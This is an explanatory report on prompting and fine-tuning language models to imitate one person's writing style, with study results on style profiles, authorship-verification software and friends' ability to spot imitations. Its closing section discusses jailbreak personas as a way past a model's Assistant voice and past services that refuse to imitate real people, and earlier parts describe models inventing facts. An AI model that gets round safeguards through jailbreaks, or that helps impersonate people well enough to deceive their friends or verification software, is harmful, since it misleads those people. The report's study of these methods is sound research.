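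Some repetition is natural. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 identical sentences when they compared two sets of reviews by the same people. One reviewer in the study by Patel and colleagues ends every review with the same copyright-style line, and a ban on all repeated wording would remove that habit. Joan can allow her greeting and signature, forbid the model from copying any other phrase of more than three or four words from the samples, and then search the draft for copied phrases. A short program can do this search more reliably than the model can.

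A model often invents facts when it copies a writer's habit but lacks the material the habit requires. *PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who quotes poems with full attribution. A model imitating this blogger was told only that the post concerned a poem about reverence, so it made up an anonymous poem, supposedly found in an old prayer book. Joan's notes should supply every fact, and the prompt should tell the model to leave a marked gap where it needs another. She could also label the samples as examples of style and say that their names, dates and events do not apply.

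The notes also affect the style. Sawant had a model write blog posts with no information about the author. When the prompt contained the opening of the author's real post, another model judged that the generated post and the real one could be by the same person in 50% of cases, compared with 22% when the prompt contained a neutral summary. Style leaking from the prompt makes an imitation look better than it is in a test, but it can help in daily use. Notes that Joan types in her own words serve as another writing sample, though if she pastes in Tom's invitation, his phrasing may leak into her reply.

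### Extracting a style profile

A style profile is a written description of how someone writes, drawn from the samples rather than from memory. Patel and colleagues had a model fill in 28 aspects of style, covering matters such as hedging, sentence length, opening moves and layout. For most aspects, it had to state a pattern, quote evidence and note what the writer avoids. If the samples did not show something, it had to say so. A short profile of Joan in the same form could look like this:

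| Aspect | Pattern | Evidence | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | First name, comma, then the news or the answer | "yes to the new chairs" | "Dear", polite preliminaries |
| Length | Three sentences, 28 to 33 words in all | All three emails | Long explanations |
| Humour | One dry remark, in the second sentence | "that nobody stands at" | A second joke, exclamation marks |
| Ending | What to do next and when, then "Joan" | "by Wednesday and I'll sign it" | Thanks, "kind regards" |
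| Turning down invitations | Not observable from the samples | None | Unknown |

Profiles need checking, and the quotations make that easy. One profile that Patel and colleagues print in full gives the writer's average sentence length as 24 words, but the two sentences quoted as evidence have 13 and 21 words, and the profile gives the wrong count for both. It also lists dashes as part of the writer's formatting, when they only separated the samples in the prompt. A program can count the words, and a person can usually spot formatting mistakes like this one.

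Even a correct profile describes only the samples. This profile described the writer as avoiding personal pronouns, but the abstract the model had to imitate contains "we propose". Three emails are even weaker evidence. In the one about her inbox, Joan joins two sentences with a comma, and nobody could tell from a single case whether this is a habit or a slip.

A profile is more useful for checking a draft than for replacing the samples. When the models in the study by Patel and colleagues wrote from the profile alone, their texts had less in common with the writer's real text in all 27 comparisons. In the full method, the model therefore drafts from the samples and uses the profile afterwards. It revises the draft, scores it from 1 to 5 on vocabulary, sentence structure, tone, organisation and formatting, and then revises again, starting with the lowest scores and leaving anything at 4 or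 5 alone.

For Joan's draft, the checklist finds five sentences instead of three, two jokes instead of one, and thanks she would not have written. The search for matches finds the copied phrases, and a comparison with her notes exposes the arrangement with Alice. After revision, the email might read:

> Tom, I can't make the office move meeting on Tuesday. The fire inspector is in at ten and I'd rather he didn't wander about on his own. I'll send you the floor plan on Monday. Joan

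The new joke follows her pattern without reusing her words. But it gives her an opinion about the inspector that wasn't in the notes, so she should read the email before sending it.

The comparison with the notes has to be a separate step. In the prompts for Patel and colleagues' full method, only the revision steps forbid new facts, and those steps also tell the model to leave the factual content alone. So a fact invented in the first draft could survive both revisions.

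Joan may not need the whole procedure for a three-line email. In the same study, a single request to study the samples, write a draft and check it before replying did almost as well as the full method. The extra steps helped mainly when a draft broke the writer's formatting habits.

### Style-eliciting prompts

A profile can sound accurate and still be a poor instruction. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (June 2026), Kim and Jurgens proposed a way to produce descriptions that have been shown to work as instructions. They started with 1,010 style features, such as short, punchy words or a premise followed by a conclusion. They combined up to ten at a time into prompts and had three models answer real questions from online forums in those styles. This gave them 1.8 million texts, each paired with the exact instruction used to produce its style.

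They next used a model trained on texts by known authors to turn each text into a style vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts in similar styles. Finally, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the instruction from the vector. To imitate someone, a user would convert that person's text into a vector, use the decoder to generate an instruction from it, and give that instruction to a chatbot. The decoder receives only the vector, so the instruction is less likely to include the subject of the text.

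Kim and Jurgens also asked an ordinary language model to read the texts and describe their style. Its descriptions matched the original instructions less well than randomly chosen instructions did. This is a reason to doubt lsusr's method and style profiles, though perhaps a weaker one than it seems. The random instructions had the same format as the correct ones, which raised their scores, and the describing model was small (8 billion parameters). On human writing, which has no correct instruction, the decoder's prompts brought a model's text closer to the target style than the ordinary imitation prompts did.

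The method requires a trained decoder, which can only output the kinds of features in its training set. The feature "Uses humor to engage" might describe Joan, but it would leave out that the joke comes in the second sentence.

### Choosing a prompt by likelihood

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggested a way to compare prompts in the comments on lsusr's post. A good prompt for imitating lsusr should make lsusr's real texts more probable. The user can therefore take many candidate prompts, put each one in front of the real texts and measure how well the model predicts them. The model writes nothing during this test. The score of a prompt *p* is the mean log-probability of the texts:

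*S*(*p*) = (1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | *p*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the *N* tokens of the real texts, and *P* is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Log-probabilities are negative, so the best prompt has the score closest to zero.

Suppose Joan compares two prompts on the last three words of "the third-floor printer is dead again". Prompt A announces emails from an office manager, and prompt B announces short emails from an office manager with a dry sense of humour. With invented probabilities, and counting each word as one token:

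| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "dead" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "again" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All three words | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Mean log-probability | −1.54 | −1.07 |

Prompt B is better because it makes the words four times as probable. A real comparison would use thousands of words, since with only three, a prompt could score higher by chance.

Gwern suggested this but reported no results. A high score can mislead in at least two ways. A prompt that mentions printers and parking would score well on Joan's emails without describing her style, and a prompt that contained the emails themselves would score even better. The test texts should therefore not be used to write the prompt, and should preferably be on other subjects. The user also needs a model that gives probabilities for text it did not write, which usually means one with open weights.

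### Contrasting the person with similar writers

Much of what a model finds in someone's writing is common to the genre. Joan's emails are short and informal, but so are most emails between colleagues. Suppose her manager, Neil, also skips the greeting and writes three sentences, but never jokes and always puts the deadline first. Comparing their emails shows that the dry remark and the request at the end are Joan's own. Comparing her emails with a novelist's prose would mostly pick out features common to emails.

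lsusr used this idea when he asked what set him apart from similar writers. Sawant tested a more explicit version, giving a model three samples by the target blogger and three by other bloggers, labelled as styles to avoid. The prompt also compared the target's average sentence length and range of vocabulary with those of the others, and listed the target's most frequent function words, such as "the" and "of".

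A contrast can push the model too far. If it takes "avoid Neil's style" literally, it may drop the short sentences that Joan and Neil share, or put a joke in every line because jokes distinguish her from him. It is safer to list the differences and tell the model to follow Joan's samples in everything else. On Sawant's main measure of authorship, the contrast did no better than ordinary samples.

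### Retrieving facts and past messages

So far, Joan has had to choose the samples and write the notes herself. A retrieval system automatically searches her past messages and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. Patel and colleagues used a program to turn the new task and each old text into vectors, then select the four texts that best matched the task. For an email to Tom, a similar system could look for earlier messages in which Joan turned something down, which would fill the gap in her profile. It could also take the time of the inspection from her calendar.

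A commenter on lsusr's post reported good results with a simpler version of this. He gave the model a list of the main facts about himself, in order of importance, along with pieces of his writing.

The search may pick a message because its subject matches, even though its style is wrong. Joan's letter to the fire service would match the word "inspector", but she presumably writes to officials more formally than to Tom. Old messages also contain outdated facts, such as a date that has since changed. Near-copies make a phrase look like a fixed habit. In the profile that Patel and colleagues print, two of the four samples were almost identical. A system can reduce these errors by searching for facts and style samples separately, dating the facts and dropping near-copies.

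### Base models and post-trained models

Several commenters on lsusr's experiment thought he was using the wrong kind of model. One said an acquaintance had tried to imitate the commenter's writing with post-trained models, and the results were "very cringe" whatever he did. When the acquaintance switched to a base model, it matched the voice almost exactly, with no special tricks. Gwern thought several of lsusr's complaints, including the missing jokes and the groupthink, were typical of post-trained models, and suggested trying the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.

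These are anecdotes, one of them second-hand, and nobody in the discussion compared the two kinds of model on the same task. The claim is still plausible, because a base model has no Assistant persona for the prompt to override. With a post-trained model, imitation begins to resemble jailbreaking because, as Gwern remarked, prompting such a model often means working against its training.

Base models are harder to use. lsusr replied that he preferred their attitude, but that ChatGPT followed instructions, didn't start repeating itself and made fewer things up. Instead of simply asking a base model to decline the meeting, Joan would have to write a document that her email would naturally complete, for example her old emails with their headers, then Tom's invitation, then the header of her reply. The document would also have to include the facts, perhaps as an entry from her calendar.

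### Fine-tuning on one person's texts

Fine-tuning puts the person's habits into the model's parameters, so they no longer have to fit into a prompt. The model can learn from thousands of texts and pick up how the person writes to different people, but it learns facts, interests and old mistakes along with the style.

*Making of #IAN* describes an early attempt with GPT-J, an open base model from 2021. The writer trained it on about 50 megabytes of emails, chat messages and personal notes, equivalent to roughly 300,000 emails the length of Joan's. The model picked up the writer's interests and the disjointed form of unedited notes. It was still a base model, so it responded to a question about the capital of Spain with a string of further questions. Half-finished sentences and the openings of lists worked better as prompts.

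Training on other people's text can weaken the imitation. The blogger nostalgebraist fine-tuned a series of base models to run a Tumblr bot. The first versions, built on GPT-2, had the blogger's surface style and favourite topics but made little sense. Later versions used better models and a growing collection of other Tumblr blogs, and the bot drifted towards a generic Tumblr voice even when writing under nostalgebraist's name. A final round of training on nostalgebraist's blog alone brought much of the voice back, at least in the blogger's own judgement. But the bot also chose each post from about ten candidates, mainly by the likes and reblogs it was likely to get, which again made the imitation less close.

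A fine-tuned model can be just as wrong about facts as one working from a prompt. *Making of #IAN* reports that the model often described real people doing plausible things, but never an event that had happened. But the writer suspected that someone could extract true details with enough effort. The training text included conversations with other people, so the writer did not release the model and refused to let anyone else question it unsupervised.

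## How close does the imitation come?

A chatbot can pick up a person's more obvious habits from a few samples, and an imitation can fool some of that person's friends in a short chat. Software that compares writing styles is harder to fool. In two 2026 studies, it typically rated imitations as less similar to the target's writing than an unrelated person's writing would be. The one model that often passed had copied many of its sentences. Fine-tuned models seem to come closer than prompted ones, but researchers have mostly tested them with other measures.

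### Measuring the distance between two texts

Authorship verification means judging from style whether two texts have the same author. A widely used tool for this is LUAR, short for Learning Universal Authorship Representations. Like the model that Kim and Jurgens used, LUAR turns a text into a style vector. Its developers trained it on millions of Reddit posts so that posts by the same user would get similar vectors and posts by different users would get dissimilar ones. A program can then compare two new texts by the distance between their vectors:

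distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are therefore 0.4 apart, and identical vectors have a distance of 0.

Researchers need texts by known authors to decide which distances suggest a single author. Gupta and Ishihara used Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. They measured the distance between pairs of reviews, which averaged 0.197 when the same person wrote both and 0.371 when different people did. A threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best, so two reviews less than 0.265 apart count as one person's work.

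LUAR sometimes places two texts by different authors closer together than two by the same author, because a person's writing varies and some strangers write alike. But given a random pair of each kind, it would place the same-author pair closer together about 96% of the time.

### Six commercial models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara applied this threshold to imitations by six commercial models from late 2025. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles and kept only people whose reviews all lay within 0.265 of one another, so every genuine review by these people would have passed the test.

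They divided six reviews by each person into two sets of three, with about 2,100 words in each set. They gave a model one set and asked it for a 600-to-900-word review of a product from a category that the set did not cover. The simple prompt contained only instructions to learn the style and write. The detailed prompt added instructions to match sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and not to copy. Each model wrote 400 reviews in all. The table shows how many were close enough to the samples to count as the same author's work.

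| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of reviewers probably made the task easier than usual, because consistent writers were the easiest to imitate. But each model had only one attempt and could not check its draft against the samples and revise it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. Gupta and Ishihara call their results a snapshot and recommend repeating the test as models improve.

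### Copying mistaken for imitation

Gemini passed so often largely because it copied. Gupta and Ishihara counted identical sentences and also measured partial copying by comparing three-word phrases. They divided the number of phrases two sentences share by the number of distinct phrases across both, so an exact copy scores 1. Gemini's adapted complaint about convincing "the developers" and the original complaint about Fitbit contain ten distinct phrases between them and share five, so the score is 0.5.

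The highest score between a reviewer's samples and the imitation averaged more than 0.9 across reviewers for Gemini under both prompts. The average was 0.33 between two sets of genuine reviews by the same person. Near-copies even became slightly more common under the detailed prompt.

LUAR cannot distinguish a writer's habitual phrases from copied ones, so a text assembled from someone's old sentences will resemble that person's writing. Gemini's reviews also came closer to the target when they shared more words with the samples, which was not true of the other five models. Gupta and Ishihara did not rescore Gemini's reviews without the copied sentences, so it is unclear how many would have passed on style alone. They consider Claude's much lower pass rate better evidence of real imitation.

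The other five models copied too little. They averaged between 0.09 and 0.29 on the same measure, so they repeated the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers themselves did. The averages for GPT-5.2 Pro and Grok fell further under the detailed prompt, which banned copying.

### The model fingerprint

An imitation also contains its model's fingerprint, the habits of wording that persist whatever persona the model plays. Gupta and Ishihara trained simple classifiers to sort the reviews into seven groups, one for each model and one for people. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time, even when they used only counts of words and word pairs. They correctly labelled more than 95% of the human reviews but fewer than 74% of Gemini's, which they most often mislabelled as human. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro were hard to tell apart.

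Most of the useful clues were ordinary words, such as "the", "it", "I've" and "don't", which all seven groups used at different rates. A few were more distinctive, such as "compared", the best clue to Grok, and "great", one of the best clues to a human reviewer.

Several contractions appear twice in the list of clues, probably because the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, part of the fingerprint is typography that a user could remove with find-and-replace. LUAR may also be sensitive to this difference, which would make some imitations look further from their targets than their wording alone would.

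### Four methods and 50 bloggers

Sawant used LUAR to compare ways of prompting a model to imitate 50 bloggers who wrote between 1999 and 2004. The main model was Qwen 3 32B, an open model. For each of five posts per blogger, Qwen wrote its own post from a neutral summary of the subject. The prompt also included either no information about the blogger, five samples of the blogger's writing, only a style profile, or samples that Qwen had to contrast with other bloggers' posts.

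Sawant reports similarities instead of distances, so higher scores mean a closer match. Each score compares five generated posts with five real ones. The table also shows the verdicts of another language model, GLM-4 32B, which checked each generated post for five traits of the blogger's style and separately judged whether the same person could have written it and a real post.

| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Traits found by the AI judge | Judged to be the same author |
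|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no information | 0.484 | 38.4% | 22% |
| Qwen, five samples | 0.508 | 43.3% | 31% |
| Qwen, style profile | 0.502 | 54.2% | 29% |
| Qwen, samples and contrast | 0.494 | 44.7% | 36% |
| Another blogger's posts | 0.626 | 39.0% | 7% |
| The same blogger's other posts | 0.756 | 42.7% | 30% |

With every method, Qwen's writing was further from the blogger's, as measured by LUAR, than an unrelated blogger's writing was. The best method scored only 0.024 better than giving Qwen no information about the blogger, and the differences among the three methods were too small to rank them.

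The samples and profiles had some effect. Qwen's posts were slightly closer to the intended blogger, at 0.497 on average, than to the wrong ones, at 0.459. Posts that Qwen wrote for the same blogger had a similarity of 0.932 to one another, compared with 0.858 for posts written for different bloggers. LUAR scores were therefore usually enough to identify which of Qwen's posts had the same target, even though none of the posts came near the target. Even posts for different bloggers were more like one another than like the bloggers Qwen was imitating.

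Models also resemble one another. When Sawant repeated the test with GLM-4 as the writer, its posts had a similarity of 0.753 to Qwen's, almost as high as the 0.756 between two sets of posts by the same blogger.

#### Why the AI judge preferred style profiles

The AI judge found far more of the blogger's traits in posts written from a style profile than in the others, but LUAR showed no such advantage. Sawant attributes this to the profile method and the judge working in the same way. To make a profile, a model read up to ten of the blogger's posts and listed what stood out. To prepare its questions, the judge also read ten posts and listed five traits that stood out. Qwen therefore wrote from a list much like the one the judge used to score its posts.

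The blogger's own posts support this explanation. The judge found 42.7% of the traits in them, fewer than in the imitations from profiles. A model with a checklist tries to include every habit, though a real writer doesn't display them all in every post. Sawant also had the judge list the traits three times for the same bloggers, and the lists had little in common.

The question about authorship was not much better. The judge accepted the contrast method's posts more often than the blogger's own. It even accepted posts that Qwen wrote without any information about the blogger more often than posts by other bloggers. A likely reason is that Qwen's posts were on the same subjects as the real posts beside them.

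#### Does LUAR simply react to machine text?

LUAR's developers trained it on Reddit posts by people, so it may give machine text unusual vectors for reasons that have little to do with how well the text captures someone's style. If so, a score below 0.626 would not mean that a reader would find a stranger's writing more like the target's than the imitation is.

The texts also differed in form, so some of the distance between them comes from the task. Qwen wrote two or three paragraphs from a summary, while the bloggers wrote whatever they liked. One real post was a list of links to entries from a year earlier, but Qwen's versions of it were reflections on the passing of time.

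Sawant replies that all of Qwen's posts had the same form, yet LUAR could still identify which ones had the same target. This shows that LUAR detects traces of the target in machine text, but not how much of the remaining gap comes from style and how much from form or some general property of machine text. Researchers could test this by asking people to write posts from the same summaries.

The models were another limitation, since both Qwen and GLM-4 have 32 billion parameters and Sawant ran compressed versions of them on a single computer. With GLM-4, the scores ranged more widely, from 0.417 to 0.576, so the choice of model matters. But small models can't be the whole explanation, because most of the large commercial models in Gupta and Ishihara's test did poorly too.

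### Does fine-tuning come closer?

Sawant suspected that closing the gap would take further training. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 literary authors in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*. Their method, EDITORS, is designed to separate an author's style from the content that ordinary fine-tuning also teaches. It first trains a small add-on (an adapter) on plain restatements of an author's passages, which keep the events but drop the style. It then uses this adapter to find the directions in the model's activations that mostly carry content, removes them, and trains a second adapter on the original passages.

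Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B, trained in both ways, with GPT-4, which was only prompted. Each model wrote about a given situation in a given author's style. Six classifiers then predicted the author, and their predictions determined a style score out of 100.

| Method | Style score | Kept to the given content | Overlap with the author's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
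| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama, EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Fine-tuning gave a much stronger style, and EDITORS copied less than ordinary fine-tuning. But both fine-tuned models often strayed from the content, while GPT-4 almost never did. That would be a serious fault in everyday use, because an email could sound just like Joan Petrie and still leave out the fire inspector.

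The comparison is probably biased towards fine-tuning, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and four of the six classifiers were built with EDITORS. The other two classifiers ranked the methods in the same order, however. The classifiers also had an easier task than LUAR, because they only had to choose the most likely of 30 authors. A text can be closer to one author than to the other 29 and still be far from all of them, as Qwen's posts were, so the style scores can't show whether fine-tuned models would pass LUAR's threshold.

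### Can friends tell the difference?

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested imitations of 12 people on 114 of their friends, relatives and acquaintances. After each three-minute text chat, the participant decided whether they had been talking to the person they knew or to an AI. Some models were trained on the person's message history, while others had only a prompt with a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. Most could also look up memories drawn from the person's messages.

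| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history, with memories | 44.4% |
| The same, without memories | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memories | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memories | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memories | 25.0% |
| o1, prompted, with memories | 12.5% |
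| GPT-4o, prompted, with memories | 5.4% |

A small model fine-tuned on 500 examples did as well as the best prompted model, and it improved with more examples. But the prompts contained far fewer messages, so the table doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of having more text. All the models date from 2024.

Prompted models were recognizable as imitations because they were too polished and enthusiastic. Fine-tuned models sounded more natural, but they were recognizable by their abrupt changes of subject or opinion, perhaps because people in real chats often react to events outside the conversation. Memories made answers about the person's life more convincing, but small models sometimes brought them up when they were irrelevant.

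How often a participant texted the person being imitated mattered more than how close the two were. Even siblings had trouble if they rarely texted each other. Participants did best when they asked about current events or where the person was at that moment. Asking the partner whether it was an AI did not help, since the models stayed in character.

#### The Personal Imitation Game

A participant who is asked "person or AI?" may look for signs of a machine instead of signs of a friend. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having the participant chat with two partners at once and choose which was the friend. In the first version, all three players were people who knew each other well, and one partner pretended to be the other. The participants chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing.

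The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to imitate Wellyanto, the lead author, without fine-tuning. The prompt contained his personality scores, a style profile, a short autobiography and passages retrieved from ten years of his messages. His friends, who did not know that an AI was playing, took the model for him in 7 of 10 rounds when the other partner was a human friend imitating him. When the other partner was Wellyanto himself, they correctly chose the real Wellyanto in 13 of 20 rounds.

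Neither result differs clearly from chance. Twenty coin flips would split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. Wellyanto also had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself. Friends could barely recognise one another in the all-human version, so fooling them was not a very demanding test.

When giving their reasons, the players often said they recognised Wellyanto's habits in the AI but found them overdone. One complained of too many emojis. Another noticed that it said "let's gooooo" early in the chat, which Wellyanto usually saves for the end. A third had called it incompetent and got no reply, when the real Wellyanto would have pushed back. The prompt instructed the model to stay on topic, which may have caused some of this. Even so, when the researchers asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected that a player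 might be an AI.

#### Friends and strangers

Imitations convince strangers much more easily than people who know the person. In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), seven friends of one volunteer and five strangers ranked replies to 60 questions by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Each set contained the volunteer's real reply and several from versions of Qwen2.5-7B that drew on ten years of the volunteer's messages. The strangers had a short profile with facts such as education and work experience. Friends ranked the real reply first more often than any other, while strangers more often preferred the reply from a version that had memories but no fine-tuning.

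The strangers didn't know how the volunteer wrote, so they were judging whether a reply suited the profile. A model can match a profile well without capturing anything personal. The study had only one volunteer and a small model, but it suggests that tests with strangers are weak evidence of whether an imitation would convince people who know the person.

### When the writer is the judge

People may also misjudge their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler and colleagues had 81 people write texts in which a personal voice mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some texts alone. For others, OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the text from their notes, and they edited the draft until it sounded like them.

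As measured by LUAR, editing moved the texts about half a standard deviation closer to the person's unaided writing, and closer to that person's style than to other people's, but they remained much closer to machine text. Two people's edited texts were also more alike than one person's edited and unaided texts, so everyone had left some of the same stylistic patterns from the model in place.

The participants did not notice this. On average, they rated the texts they had edited and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. Their ratings rose with LUAR's scores, but the correlation was only 0.24.

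Some participants made changes that were clearly personal, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable", or "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". Others added clichés of their own. Baumler and colleagues think participants may have removed well-known signs of AI writing, such as long dashes, but missed subtler ones. It is also possible that LUAR measures features that people don't think of as part of their style.

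The study may exaggerate the gap. It had only a couple of unaided texts from each person for comparison, and those were written for different tasks, so a person's wedding vows might be compared with a letter of condolence. The details were also invented, and nobody would receive the letters. People might edit more carefully if a real bride or groom were going to hear the result.

### Why people are easier to fool than software

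People and software use different clues to recognize a writer. Wellyanto and colleagues sorted the clues that players mentioned in the all-human games into twelve kinds. Most groups relied on four: word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of being conscientious or outgoing. A model can copy these easily but tends to overdo them. Software can use small differences in how often someone writes "the" or "it's", which a friend would never count and a model doesn't adjust.

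The software also had more text to analyze. Messages in the Personal Imitation Game averaged about eight words, while Gupta and Ishihara gave LUAR reviews of about 700 words. LUAR does worse with less text. In Sawant's collection of blogs, it put the same-author pair closer together 76% of the time when it compared single posts, and 96% when it compared five at a time. An email as short as Joan's would give it very little text.

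When asked who wrote a text, people may also judge how good it is. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, showed participants real answers from a debate and a model's imitations of the same speakers. Participants rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. The real answers were transcripts of speech, which often reads badly on the page. When participants saw the two side by side, the imitations' advantage in authenticity shrank from 0.66 standard deviations to 0.22.

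People have one advantage over LUAR because they can draw on what they know about their friends. One player in the Personal Imitation Game recognised Wellyanto because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party.

The contrast between people and software is also weaker than it looks. None of these studies tested the same imitations on both the target's friends and LUAR. In the study by Shi and colleagues, participants also mistook the real person for an AI in almost 30% of chats, so some of the models' success came from bad guessing. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and co-authors in which more deliberate attacks fooled verification software up to 78% of the time.

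### Which authors and texts are easiest to imitate?

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, used news articles, work emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 ordinary people. They gave six models a summary of a real text and five samples of its author's writing, and also ran four of the models without the samples. They trained their own software for two tests. In the verification test, the software compared each imitation with the real text behind the summary. In the attribution test, it listed the five most likely authors among the 50 to 150 people who had written that kind of text. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, without and with samples.

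| Kind of text | Verified as the same author | Target among the five likeliest authors |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% → 97% | 88% → 92% |
| Work emails | 86% → 96% | 29% → 60% |
| Forum posts | 53% → 66% | 19% → 36% |
| Blogs | 10% → 21% | 20% → 44% |

The high pass rates for news and email are misleading, as the first figure in each cell shows. Gemini passed 94% of the verification tests on news without having seen any of the journalist's writing. The imitation had the same subject as the real article, and many journalists cover their own distinct topics, so the software could match texts by content. Gupta and Ishihara avoided this problem by changing the product category, which is one reason their pass rates are so much lower.

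The second test shows more clearly what the samples added. For emails, the samples doubled the share of imitations that pointed to the right person. Structured writing is probably somewhat easier to imitate because it leaves less room for personal habits, but these figures can't show how much easier.

Using more than two samples in the prompt made little difference, and choosing them by subject made the imitation worse. For emails, the target was among the five most likely authors in 69% of cases with random samples and 36% with samples on the same topic. Patel and colleagues got a different result by measuring word overlap. Wang, Tripto and colleagues think that samples on a single topic show too little of a writer's range. Including a few samples on other subjects may therefore produce a closer imitation, as long as they are the same kind of text.

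Very little of the output passed as human. GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, classified at least 99% of the real texts as human, but at most 55% of the imitations for any one model and kind of text. It flagged nearly all of GPT-4o's news articles, forum posts and blogs as AI writing, including ones that the verification software had accepted. An imitation can evidently match an author by one measure and still be easy to detect as AI writing by another.

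Consistent writers tend to be easier to imitate. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, the correlation between consistency and close imitation was 0.37 to 0.66 for five models, and weaker and uncertain for DeepSeek. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, since any text is on average further from scattered samples than from tightly grouped ones. But a model may also learn more from three samples when they are similar.

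How close the imitation comes also depends on the kind of question. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity count, while retrieving old messages helped most with opinions. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model sounded like the volunteer and said it liked mysteries and science fiction. The model with retrieved messages named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Combining the two methods worked best, although friends still preferred the real replies.

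## Does a jailbreak persona make the imitation better?

A jailbreak persona probably doesn't make the imitation better. It may loosen the Assistant's polite manner, but it adds its own, and a user can usually get a blunt or informal email just by asking for one. The researchers who measured imitation, including Gupta, Ishihara and Sawant, did not try jailbreak personas, so the answer has to draw on research into the Assistant's voice, how models play villains and the quality of jailbroken answers.

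### What a jailbreak persona might remove

When a chatbot drafts text for someone who would write "no, that's daft", it may produce "I have some concerns about this approach" instead. A commenter on lsusr's post said that post-training had replaced ChatGPT's "edge" with "bland non-offensiveness". If the Assistant's voice hides the person's, a prompt that moves the model away from the Assistant might improve the imitation.

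There is good evidence that post-training creates a recognisable voice. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings from news articles, essays, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. The two kinds of model received the openings in different formats, which explains part of the gap. When three pairs received them in the same format, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the post-trained versions.

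Anand and colleagues also found they could remove much of this voice. They subtracted a base model's average activations from those of its post-trained version, then removed the resulting direction while the post-trained model was writing. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points for seven of 11 models, but by less than 6 points for two others. Removing random directions, which they tried on four models, lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points.

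So moving a model away from the Assistant can change its prose a great deal. But this method works on activations and, unlike a jailbreak persona, introduces no new character. It also made the text look less like AI writing in general, which is different from making it look like a specific person's writing.

Language models seem to have particular difficulty imitating rudeness. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to social media posts as particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. A toxicity score was among the best clues for telling the models' replies from real ones. On X and Reddit, it became more important after the researchers improved the prompts. Their ranking of clues doesn't show whether the models or the real users were ruder, but the most likely explanation is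 that the models were too polite.

#### Villains and blunt people

Research on villains seems to support using a jailbreak persona. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 model versions play 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model judged the results, starting from 5 points and deducting for anything out of character. The average was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good but flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the lower scores. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) found a similar conflict between role-play and safety. Training Llama 3 8B on more dialogue by villains improved the style and knowledge of its role-play but lowered its safety scores.

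The models had the most trouble with hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, and they often replaced cunning with plain aggression. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had two scheming rulers insult and shove each other. Francis Begbie, the foul-mouthed brawler of *Trainspotting*, was among the five villains that lost the fewest points, so models can evidently play a rude character without a jailbreak. Good but flawed characters, who are closer to a blunt colleague, scored almost as well as moral paragons.

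#### Services that refuse to imitate people

A jailbreak persona might also get past a refusal to imitate a real person. Gupta and Ishihara left Perplexity out of their study because it repeatedly refused their imitation prompts. But the six models they tested wrote all 2,400 reviews, so such refusals are far from universal. Someone who wants help with her own emails can switch to a service that allows imitation.

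### What a jailbreak persona adds

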